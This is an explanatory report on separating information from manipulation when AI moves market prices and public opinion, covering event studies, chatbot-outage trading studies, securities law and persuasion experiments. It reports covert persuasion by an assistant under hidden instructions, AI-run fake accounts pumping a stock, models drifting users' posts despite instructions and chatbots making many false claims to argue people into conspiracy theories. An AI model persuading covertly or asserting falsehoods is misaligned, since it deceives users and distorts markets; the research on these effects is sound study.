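# How to tell information from manipulation when AI shifts public and market expectations

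## Shared expectations and how AI moves them

A collective expectation is what a group believes will happen, as shown by a price, a poll, a forecast or an average of individual beliefs. AI systems now move such expectations in several ways, and very different causes can produce the same movement. For example, a small battery maker's shares might trade at $32 while investors wait to hear whether a large carmaker will give it a contract, then climb to $40 overnight. At least two causes could produce the same price chart. An investor's AI tool might have found a note in the carmaker's public filings about refitting a factory for this company's type of battery, leading the investor to buy and others to follow. Or a few hundred AI-run accounts posing as happy customers might have spent the night praising the company.

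Both versions have real counterparts. In *Generative AI and Asset Management*, Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that hedge funds adopting generative AI earned abnormal returns (returns beyond what a benchmark predicts) 3–5% a year higher than those of other hedge funds. They traced part of the advantage to ChatGPT's strength in analysing information about individual firms. The praise has its counterpart in pump-and-dump schemes, in which promoters buy a cheap stock, talk it up and sell to the people who believed them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission recently formed a Retail Fraud Working Group whose targets include these schemes, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for July 2026* (2026).

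When the filing moves the price, information has reached the market. The fake customers are manipulation, which is influence that works by deceiving people, bypassing their reasoning or faking the signals they rely on. A signal is anything people observe and treat as evidence about the world, such as a trade, a post or an answer. A shared belief can also become less accurate when nobody deceived or meant to mislead anyone. This third possibility, distortion without manipulation, is easy to mistake for manipulation.

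On September 8, 2008, a 2002 article about the bankruptcy of United Airlines' parent company resurfaced online, and investors took it for current news. Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2011) found in *How Well Do Financial Markets Separate News from Noise?* that the parent company's shares fell by as much as 76% within minutes, before the Nasdaq exchange halted trading. They closed down 11.2% even though the story had been discredited by then, and took about a week to return to the level they would have had without the mistake, according to the economists' model. Other big American carriers fell by between 25.6% and 31.8% at their lowest, though the article reported nothing about them. Software played a part, although many human readers also missed the article's age. According to Google News' *Update on United Airlines story* (2008), its crawler could not recognise the story as old because the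 only date it found near the article was September 7, 2008.

### Why a price can hold more than any one person knows

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument for taking prices seriously in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that the facts an economy runs on exist only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge". No central authority could collect them all, because many are local and short-lived, such as which machine is idle or which ship is half-empty. In his example, tin grows scarce, either because a source of supply has gone or because someone has found a new use for it. The few people who know the cause bid up the price, and tens of thousands of users who don't know it start using less tin.

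Hayek thought it significant that people who use a good can respond to a change in its price without knowing the cause. This is a problem for anyone judging whether a price can be trusted, because those people will respond just as readily when a hoarder or a rumour has moved the price. Hayek was also writing about scarcity rather than prediction, so reading a share price as a forecast needs a further account of how trading pools what people know.

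*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) gives an example of how a market forms a shared estimate. A trader who thinks a price is too high sells. Other traders see the price fall, work out what the seller might have known, adjust their own estimates and trade in turn, until the price reflects what all of them know. Economists call this information aggregation, which means combining facts and judgements held by many people into one shared estimate. This is hard for traders, who must reason about what others know and about what others think they know.

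Galanis tested whether AI agents can combine what they know by trading. Each of three agents received part of the answer to a yes-or-no question, and they traded a contract that paid 1 for yes and 0 for no. The median market priced the correct outcome at 0.91. The price was close to 1 in the two easier set-ups, 0.73 in a harder one, and 0.5 in the hardest, which is no better than a coin toss. Newer models did better in all but the hardest set-up, where their prices less often strongly favored the wrong outcome but more often stayed near 0.5. Human traders also fall short. Galanis cites an analysis of 664 experimental markets in which prices reflected almost all of the public information but less than half of the private. Market prices can still be useful, though. In another study Galanis cites, prices on Kalshi, where people trade contracts on future events, matched or beat professional forecasts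 of US inflation and growth figures.

Polls and crowd forecasts pool judgements by arithmetic. Averaging helps because one person's bias tends to offset another's. Some groups refine the method, such as the forecasting team Samotsvety, which trims the extreme estimates and takes a geometric mean of the odds, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). These methods depend on people's errors being independent, meaning that they do not share a common cause. If a thousand people have read the same mistaken article, averaging their estimates will reproduce its mistake.

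Anyone with money can move a market price, unlike a poll result. In *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) point out that a large order shifts a price partly because other traders cannot rule out that the buyer knows something. How far the price shifts depends on liquidity, which is how cheaply and quickly people can trade an asset without moving its price. They found 44,976 jumps of at least five percentage points backed by heavy one-sided trading in data from the prediction market Polymarket. In the days after a jump, news articles cited that market's odds about 33% more often than usual, so odds that a few traders moved can reach people who never trade. Ibrahim and Zaki do not treat any of the jumps as proof of manipulation. A real event could have set off both the trading and the articles.

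### How far one piece of evidence should move a belief

Suppose investors think the battery maker has a 40% chance of getting the contract, and its shares are worth $50 with it and $20 without it. Leaving aside risk and interest, the price should be 0.4 × $50 + 0.6 × $20 = $32.

Then the note about the factory turns up. Its value as evidence depends on how much more likely such a note is if the contract is coming than if it isn't. Suppose the chances are 60% and 20% (carmakers refit factories for many reasons). Out of 100 situations like this one, 40 end in a contract, and 24 of those come with a note. The other 60 end without a contract, and 12 of those come with a note. So 24 of the 36 situations with a note, or two in three, lead to a contract. The price should now be 2/3 × $50 + 1/3 × $20 = $40, which means the whole jump was warranted.

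The same calculation applies to the fake customers. Their operator, the person or company that deploys an AI system and sets its instructions, would have them post praise whether or not a big contract was coming. The praise is therefore no evidence of a contract, and the price should stay at $32. But an investor who takes the posts for spontaneous customer opinion may judge such enthusiasm three times as likely at a company about to win a big contract. That investor also puts the chance of a contract at two in three, and pays $40. The investor has reasoned correctly from a false belief about where the posts came from, so a price reaction that looks rational is weak evidence that the signal behind it was genuine.

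### The routes by which AI acts on expectations

The most ordinary way AI moves expectations is by answering people's questions. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that information seeking, writing and document processing together make up 89.5% of what users bring to political conversations with AI. Weekly use of chatbots for news has risen from 7% to 10%, according to the University of Oxford's summary of the Reuters Institute's latest survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Investors took up the habit earlier. In *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information*, Blankespoor, Croom and Grant (2024) found that nearly half of 2,175 retail investors already used generative AI.

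Surveys show only that people ask AI questions, but ChatGPT's outages show that the answers affect trades, since a server failure has no obvious connection with any one company's prospects. Xiaoxue He's *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (2026) found that retail trading volume drops by 5.6% while the service is down. According to WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025), retail trades also began to match AI readings of company news almost as soon as ChatGPT came out, and stopped doing so during outages.

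An answer can also be persuasion, meaning any attempt, fair or unfair, to change beliefs or behaviour by communication. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports experiments in which UK adults discussed politics with models instructed to persuade them of a set position. Conversation with GPT-4o moved them 41% more than a static message from the same model, and with GPT-4.5 it moved them 52% more. Those instructions are an example of steering, which means instructing or training an AI system to favour a particular conclusion. The experiments show what steering can achieve, but not how often operators do it.

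AI also edits what people write to each other. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to draft and polish posts on contested topics. The models shifted the stance of the posts despite explicit instructions to preserve the author's meaning. Gemma 3, for example, shifted the posts it polished towards support on every topic except atheism, where it shifted them towards opposition.

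A small drift can add up, because people respond to edited posts and an AI system then edits their responses. In the researchers' mathematical model, each person's opinion is a blend of their starting view and the (edited) views they read. As an invented example, suppose everyone starts at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, gives 20% weight to that starting view and 80% to what others post, and each edit moves a post a tenth of the way towards 100. A single edit moves a post from 50 to 55, but after repeated rounds the group settles at about 64, even though nobody in it tried to persuade anyone.

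Every day, hundreds of millions of people come across content that AI wrote from scratch, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*. In one experiment they describe, AI-written political propaganda raised agreement by 21.2 percentage points, compared with 23 for real covert propaganda written by humans. Evidence from outside the laboratory is much more limited. Only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated, and getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it.

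Forecasting is a newer way for AI to shift shared expectations. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four leading models predict all 104 matches of the tournament. The four made the same top pick in 92% of matches, and none beat the betting market on the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between stated probabilities and results. Some of that agreement is to be expected, since favourites are often obvious. But the models also relied on the market, citing it in 12% to 100% of their forecasts, depending on the model. Four AI forecasts and a betting price that all agree therefore amount to fewer than five independent opinions, possibly far fewer.

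Finally, AI systems also trade. Galanis notes that Robinhood, a large US retail broker, announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which AI agents traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. When the agents had a sound estimate of the asset's true value, every increase in their share of the market brought the price closer to that value. When they were all also given the same commentary, which claimed that the estimate was 25–30% too high, a larger share of AI traders made the price less accurate. With only AI traders, the average error reached five to seven times its baseline. The commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower figure, so the result doesn't separate the effect of believing the claim from that of following the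 instruction.

More traders did not help, for a reason that a formula makes plain. Take the part of each agent's trading that is not a response to the gap between price and value. If it has variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between agents, then the average over N agents has variance

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding agents shrinks only the term divided by N, so the variance can't fall below ρσ². In a separate test on seven models, Ross and colleagues put this minimum at 0.010, compared with a variance of 0.021 for a single model. Even an unlimited number of such models would leave about half the variance of one.

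### Why movement and AI involvement settle nothing

The size of a shift in belief doesn't show whether manipulation caused it. Bengio and colleagues compare the propaganda study with other experiments, including one in which conversations with AI cut belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points, an effect still present two months later. That shift was similar in size to the one caused by propaganda, but it came from a chatbot rebutting false beliefs.

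AI involvement is no better as a test. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) also used ChatGPT's outages, and concluded that trading with AI assistance makes share prices more informative in the long run. In the simulation by Ross and colleagues, the same kinds of agent improved the price or badly distorted it, depending on the commentary they had read. Whether the distortion counts as manipulation depends on who wrote that commentary and why, which the agents' trades would not reveal.

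AI may shift expectations without anyone intending to manipulate them. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that AI traders reproduce the biases of human investors, with measurable effects on market stability. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a slower process, in which an AI system learns from what people believe and people then learn from the AI. In their model everyone ends up sharing one belief, and the learning gap is the distance between that belief and the plain average of what each person knew at the start. Suppose three people begin with honest estimates of 90, 100 and 110, which average 100. If the AI and the conversations around it end up giving these estimates weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, the group settles on 97, a learning gap of 3. Acemoglu and colleagues show that when the AI updates too quickly on beliefs it has already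 shaped, no choice of training weights reliably improves on having no AI, but some choices do when it updates slowly enough.

### What the three bodies of work protect

Securities law is meant to keep prices honest. It covers what people tell the market and how they trade, and it applies to half-truths (statements that are literally true but misleading because of what they leave out) as well as lies. US securities fraud law also requires scienter, a guilty state of mind, which usually means intent to deceive or recklessness. Researchers who study group judgement focus on whether the shared estimate is sound. They check whether the group ended up closer to the truth and whether its members' errors were independent, regardless of anyone's intentions. Philosophers who write about manipulation and researchers who run persuasion experiments focus on the individual's ability to reason. Many of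 them distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which relies on honest argument, though Bengio and colleagues note that researchers disagree about where to draw the line.

None of these fields prescribes an order for asking the questions, and their answers can conflict. The United Airlines crash was clearly a failure of group judgement, but a fraud case against the crawler's owner would have had to prove scienter when the crawler had only misread a date. The battery maker example can produce the opposite conflict. Suppose the carmaker awards the contract a week after the fake praise, and the shares rise to $50. The $40 price was then more accurate than $32, but everyone who bought because of the fake accounts was still deceived.

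## Establishing what moved and what AI caused

A price chart or a pair of polls can show that an expectation changed. To measure how much of the change AI caused, researchers must estimate what would have happened without it. For a share price, economists base that estimate on the stock's past movements and how the rest of the market moved that day. For opinions, researchers usually compare people who received a message with similar people who did not.

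"Without AI" is ambiguous, though. In the propaganda experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, AI-written text persuaded people almost as well as human-written propaganda. The AI text accounts for the whole shift if people would otherwise have seen no propaganda. If they would otherwise have seen propaganda written by a human, using AI made it no more persuasive, but may have made it cheaper to produce.

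### Separating a stock's move from the market's

Shares tend to rise and fall together, so a company's bad day may just be the market's bad day. An event study, the method that MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, sets out, measures what an event did to a company's value by looking at its share price around that time. In the most common version, the analyst subtracts the return that the stock would normally have earned given the market's movement:

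abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the stock's usual return on a day when the market is flat, and β is how strongly the stock responds to the market. Analysts estimate both from a period before the event. EventStudyTools' *Event Study Application Blueprint* notes that MacKinlay's example used 250 days, and that the length of the period has little effect on results beyond about 100 days.

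Suppose a stock falls 6% on a day when the market falls 1%, and that α = 0 and β = 1.2. Given the market's fall, the stock's expected return is 1.2 × −1% = −1.2%. The abnormal return is therefore −6% − (−1.2%) = −4.8%.

Whether that is a lot depends on the stock. If its abnormal returns have a standard deviation (a measure of their usual spread) of 1.5%, a 4.8% fall is more than three standard deviations and unlikely to be chance. At a small, volatile company with a standard deviation of 4%, a fall that big might happen every couple of weeks with no particular cause.

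Adding the abnormal returns on the following days to the initial −4.8% shows how long the shift lasted. If the stock then beats its expected return by 3% and by another 1.5%, the total is about −0.3% and the shift has nearly disappeared. If the stock instead moves as expected, the 4.8% loss remains. A reversal suggests that investors overreacted. A lasting fall is weaker evidence that they were right, because a false story can go uncorrected for a long time.

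The method also needs a benchmark that the event did not affect. The old United Airlines story also lowered the share prices of other big American carriers, so an analyst who used an airline share index as the benchmark would have subtracted much of the drop and underestimated the story's effect. A broad market index has the same weakness when the story concerns the whole economy, as Citrini Research's February 2026 scenario of an AI-driven economic crisis did.

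### Other news on the same day

The formula removes the market's movement but leaves in everything else that happened to the company. Suppose that on the day of the 4.8% abnormal fall, the company announced poor earnings before trading opened, and AI-run accounts spread a false report of a product recall at 11:00. If the company's shares have typically fallen 3% after poor earnings, that leaves 1.8 points for the recall story. But if those past falls ranged from 1% to 5%, the story might account for as much as 3.8 points or none. The online textbook chapter *Event Studies* therefore treats abnormal returns as a description of how prices moved, which shows cause and effect only under further assumptions.

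Precise timing helps establish cause. If the stock had already lost most of the 4.8% by 10:59, the recall story did not cause most of the fall. Ekkayokkaya et al. (2023), in *Event study methods in corporate governance studies*, advise keeping the window around an event as short as possible and dating the event from when the market first learned of it. But EventStudyTools points out that a short window misses information that leaked early or that investors took time to digest. With AI-written rumours, it may also be hard to establish when the rumour first appeared, since the copy an investigator finds may not be the first.

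### What happens to trading when a chatbot fails

An event study can estimate how one story affected one price, but not how much AI tools matter to trading in general. To estimate that, economists have used outages as natural experiments, because an outage accidentally takes the tool away from everyone at once.

Cheng and colleagues studied trading during eight ChatGPT outages in US market hours between February and August 2023. *Generative AI and the stock market*, by Chong, reports that the outages lasted from about 18 minutes to four hours. It puts the fall in trading volume at roughly 10% of the average, while *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, by Lee, puts it at roughly 6% for the same study. Volume did not drop until about half an hour into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information, not to place orders. Volume also fell more at companies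 that had just released news, which is consistent with that use.

The 5.6% drop in retail trading comes from a larger study, *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026), which covers 21 outages in 2023 and 2024 that lasted about 101 minutes on average. The study splits each outage into five-minute intervals and compares each stock's trading with its trading at the same times of day on the previous five trading days. This removes lasting differences between companies and the daily rhythm of trading, which is busiest near the open and the close.

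Other news could still explain some of the fall in volume. Four of the 21 outages fell on days when the US government published inflation figures or the Federal Reserve released minutes of its meetings, which can move trading across the whole market. When He dropped those four, the estimated fall in volume barely changed. He also ran a placebo test, pretending each outage had happened a day earlier, and found no significant drop.

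The studies differ more on price accuracy, or how close a market price is to the asset's true value. Both found that trades moved prices less during ChatGPT outages, by 15% in He's data. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer well-informed people were trading, and conclude that ChatGPT makes prices more informative in the long run. In He's interpretation, the drop is a sign that the market worked better without ChatGPT, because retail investors went back to trading against recent price moves, which makes it easier for others to buy and sell. Since the same measurement supports both conclusions, it can't show on its own whether ChatGPT helps or harms the market.

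The other evidence in He's study is how prices moved afterwards. Heavy retail selling tended to come before further price falls over the next few minutes, which reversed within three to five days, a pattern typical of overreaction. The reversal was weaker during outages, although in the main test the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The difference was clearer once He separated out selling that other mechanisms could explain.

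Timing may account for part of the disagreement. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* reports that prices absorbed information more slowly during outages, which is evidence that ChatGPT helped, but also that the gains in efficiency peaked about 10.5 months after ChatGPT's launch, around October 2023. All eight outages that Cheng and colleagues studied came before then, while He's sample runs to the end of 2024, though many of its outages are also from 2023. Cheng told Lee that the benefit they found came from a relatively small number of users and might not last if everyone adopted the same tool.

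An outage can also mislead an analyst about who uses AI. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, matched a registry of 5,868 AI outages with automated trading on the Ethereum blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour failure at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of accounts releasing new trading programs fell to about two-thirds of normal. Arbitrage programs already running, which profit from price differences between exchanges, continued as usual. An analyst who looked only at the trades would have concluded that these traders didn't use AI, when they relied on it to write the software.

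Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT allowed a different comparison because it affected only one country. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues compared Italian financial analysts with foreign analysts covering the same companies. If the Italians went from 10 forecasts a month to 7 while the foreigners went from 10 to 9, the ban would account for a drop of 2, since output fell by 1 even without it. Bertomeu and colleagues found that the Italians did issue fewer forecasts relative to the foreigners. They also ran the analysts' reports through tools that detect AI-generated text and found that AI use had fallen.

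These results are all averages, and an average fall in retail volume across 2,340 stocks doesn't explain why one of them dropped on a particular afternoon. The data also didn't include the questions investors asked or the answers they received. Some investors probably switched to another chatbot, in which case the true effect of AI is larger than the estimate. The studies make it plausible that AI answers influenced trading during a single suspicious price move, but an investigator would still need the answers and the trades.

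### Measuring a change of opinion

Suppose support for a policy rises from 50% to 56% among people who talked to a persuasive chatbot. Support also rises from 50% to 53% among people who didn't use it, perhaps because of a televised debate, so the chatbot accounts for only 3 of the 6 points. This comparison is valid only if the two groups were alike to begin with. People who choose to discuss politics with a chatbot differ from people who don't, so researchers assign participants to the groups at random, which makes the groups similar on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure.

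The comparison group often has a conversation about an unrelated topic, so that the difference reflects the argument and not the experience of chatting. It may instead see the kind of persuasion that campaigns already use. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) report two experiments with 19,145 people in which AI models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

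Most such trials pay people to have one conversation on a topic that the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

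- One group used an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against the person's existing view of universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.
- A control group used the assistant without those instructions.
- The remaining group also used the unmodified assistant, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

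Universal basic income is a regular government payment to everyone. Velez and colleagues chose it because few Americans have firm views on it and it comes up naturally in talk about jobs and money, so covert persuasion had a good chance of working.

After eight weeks, the covert assistant had moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations in the direction it argued. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. To illustrate these effects, Velez and colleagues treated a survey question about a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote. Covert persuasion shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), so the true effect on the vote could be zero. The open conversation shifted it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9).

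On the five-point scale that participants used, the open conversation moved the average answer by 0.49 points, or about 12% of the scale's range. The same shift becomes 21 percentage points in the imagined vote, because a small change of mind can move someone from neutral to support. A headline figure for AI persuasion therefore means little unless the reader knows which scale it uses.

### Reach, effect and fading

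*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. The average change in a population is the share of people reached multiplied by the average change among those reached. If 2% of voters had a conversation that shifted their votes by 21 points, the electorate would shift by only 0.42 points (0.02 × 21), though that could still decide a very close election.

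Five weeks into the eight-week trial, only a third of the people with the covert assistant had come across any mention of basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to the assistant's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page, but 40% still never encountered the subject.

Low reach explains only part of the small effect, however. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations among people who heard the argument because of their assignment. That is twice the overall effect but only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with few, but their views shifted no further. Velez and colleagues suggest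 that a passing mention is weaker than a sustained argument. Sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words in covert conversations and 212 in open ones.

People who track AI influence campaigns can make the opposite mistake of treating reach as effect. Five million views of a bot network's posts is a measure of exposure. Without a comparison group, opinion could have changed a lot or not at all.

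Trials can overstate or understate AI's influence in ordinary use. Survey experiments pay people to sit through political arguments that many would otherwise avoid. Velez and colleagues paid for at least ten conversations a week, which probably created more opportunities for persuasion than ordinary use would. They cite Anthropic's figures showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude during one week of September 2026. But their participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, which may have put them on guard. The researchers also changed only the assistant's instructions, whereas a company could also train a model to be more persuasive.

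Survey effects may also fade, and a trial that measures opinion only once, immediately after the conversation, can't show whether they do. The 21-point shift is what participants reported at that point, so it doesn't show how they would have voted a month later. In a side experiment on the same platform, an assistant that presented social media favourably moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and about 60% of that shift (0.101) remained three weeks later. Other effects have also lasted for weeks. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI reduced people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days.

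### Why a large effect is not a guilty one

The methods described so far measure only how far a belief moved. An event study gives −4.8% whether the recall story was true or false. Opinion trials have a similar limit. According to *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026), most of them don't examine whether people regard the persuasion as legitimate.

Telling people that AI wrote a message does not always change how much it persuades them, though many people would consider such disclosure important to whether persuasion is fair. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policy. The messages shifted their views by almost 10 points. Labelling the messages as the work of an AI or a human expert made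 no difference to the shift, even though most participants believed the labels.

In the basic income trial, the size of the effect would be a misleading sign of manipulation. An openly persuasive conversation moved people by 21 points, and participants readily recognised it as an attempt to change their minds, while an assistant that hid its instructions for eight weeks moved them by about 1 point.

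## Checking whether the statements were true and complete

The next check is whether what people were told was true and complete. Everything in the old United Airlines article may well have been correct in 2002, but it misled investors in 2008 because they could not see its date.

### What the law treats as misleading

In the United States, the main rule against misleading investors is the SEC's Rule 10b-5(b). It applies to statements made in connection with buying or selling securities, and it bans both untrue statements of a material fact and leaving out a material fact needed to keep the speaker's other statements from being misleading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corporation v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024, text on FindLaw), the Supreme Court held that the ban on omissions covers half-truths but not pure silence.

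The word "material" excludes trivial facts. Under the test the Supreme Court adopted in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), an omitted fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the "total mix" of available information. For an event that may not happen, courts weigh how likely it is and how much it would matter. A fact that cuts the battery maker's chance of a contract from 40% to 20% takes $6 off a $32 share (0.2 × the $30 per share the contract is worth), which few investors would ignore. A fact that cuts the chance by a tenth of a percentage point takes off three cents. The Court has declined to set a numerical threshold.

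Macquarie's subsidiary stored bulk liquids, including a fuel oil that typically contains about 3% sulphur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a 0.5% sulphur limit for ships' fuel, to take effect in 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for this fuel oil was in decline, and its stock fell by about 41%. Moab Partners, an investor, sued, arguing that an SEC regulation had required Macquarie to describe such known trends.

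The Court ruled that breaking a disclosure rule is not enough for a private claim under Rule 10b-5(b). The omission must also make something the company said misleading. The Court gave the example of a child who eats a whole cake. Saying nothing about it is a pure omission, but admitting only to having had dessert is a half-truth. Another example is a seller who tells a buyer about two roads planned near a property but not about a third that might cut through it.

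A company that stays silent can still break other laws. A separate statute makes companies liable for leaving required facts out of a registration statement, the document they file before selling securities to the public. The SEC can also punish breaches of its own disclosure rules. The Court did not decide exactly when a statement becomes a misleading half-truth.

For AI systems that is likely to be the harder question, because a chatbot seldom stays silent. If it declines to discuss the battery maker, it has made a pure omission. If an investor asks for the main risks and it lists four of the five that matter, the investor will reasonably assume that there is no fifth, just as the buyer assumes there is no third road. (A hidden financial stake in the outcome is an omission too, but about the source and not about the company.)

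Some laws do not cover half-truths. Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* describes the case of a man named Thompson, who was convicted after saying he had borrowed $110,000 from a bank. He had borrowed that sum, but had later borrowed more. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the ruling against him because the statute banned false statements and did not mention misleading ones.

European Union law is broader than Rule 10b-5(b) in that it can reach people who carelessly spread false information. Under Article 12(1)(c) of the Market Abuse Regulation, market manipulation includes spreading information or rumours, by any means including the internet, that give or are likely to give false or misleading signals about the supply, demand or price of a financial instrument. The rule applies if the person knew, or ought to have known, that the information was false or misleading. Suppose an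 investor passes a chatbot's summary on to 100,000 followers without checking it, and the summary contains an invented product recall. A US fraud claim would fail if the investor honestly believed the summary and was not reckless, but in the EU the investor could be liable for failing to check.

*Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation* (Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg, 2018) uses the term misstatement manipulation for schemes that combine a false statement with a trade that profits from it. Someone who bought 10,000 battery shares at $32, ran the fake customer accounts and sold at $40 would make $80,000. Fox and colleagues analyse this as a kind of informed trading, since the person who planted the story knows it is false and other traders do not.

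### More facts, and more of them wrong

The UK experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* are the largest study of what makes a chatbot's arguments persuasive. Between December 2024 and May 2025, researchers tested 19 models with 76,977 adults on 707 political issues. They randomly varied the model's strategy, including telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, and concentrating on facts and evidence.

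Models told to use facts were the most persuasive, moving opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point.

The researchers then used an AI model with web search to score 466,769 claims for accuracy from 0 to 100. Its scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a subset (a correlation of 0.84). It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not, but accuracy tended to fall in the conditions that made models more persuasive. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when the model was told to rely on facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also estimated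 that a chatbot with every setting chosen for persuasion would make 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7%, or between six and seven, would be inaccurate. The average chatbot in the study made 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

However, the inaccurate claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. They also did not find that inaccurate claims added to persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A plausible explanation for the inaccuracies is that a model pushed to keep producing facts runs short of good ones. If so, a dozen false claims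 in a persuasive conversation are a real fault but may not be why people changed their minds.

The researchers suggested that AI might beat even elite human persuaders because it can produce so much information so quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that it now does. The human persuaders included elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions.

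### Accuracy on the two sides of an election

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes similar experiments before three national elections. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that argued for one of two candidates, then compared the two groups' preferences on a scale from 0 to 100. Among 2,306 Americans choosing between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, the groups ended up 2.9 points apart. The gap was about 10 points in both Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118 participants).

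Facts mattered here too. When the researchers told the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence, the gap shrank to about 4 points in Canada and 2 in Poland. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that roughly a third of the American effect remained a month later.

Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that the chatbots were instructed to stick to facts, but their claims for the more right-wing candidate were less accurate in all three countries. The accuracy gap on a 100-point scale was 22.5 points in the US, 4.7 in Canada and 6.3 in Poland. In the US, the less accurate side still persuaded people. The share intending to vote for Trump rose by 1.4 percentage points after a pro-Trump conversation, and the share intending to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 points after a pro-Harris one. The difference between the two increases is small enough to be chance.

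The AI model scoring the claims could itself have been biased, so Lin and colleagues showed 80 of its American ratings to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans. On average, the mixed group agreed with every rating. The researchers also had 12 other models write opening arguments for the two American candidates, and found a similar difference in accuracy. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the cause is an imbalance in what the models "know". The researchers had steered each chatbot towards a candidate but had not asked any chatbot to lie. An investigator who finds more errors on one side of a chatbot's political answers therefore can't conclude that the operator put them there.

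### Arguing people into conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether true arguments are naturally more convincing than false ones. If they were, people would have some protection even against a chatbot that lies. Each of the 3,996 American participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for or against it. A fact-check in the first three experiments rated 91% of the theories as false, so the chatbots arguing against them were usually defending the correct position.

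The table gives the average change in belief, in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
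| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

Both versions of GPT-4o that were free to lie were about as good at talking people into a theory as out of it. Very large shifts in belief, however, were more common when the chatbot argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Participants rated the chatbot arguing for the theory and the one arguing against it as about equally unbiased.

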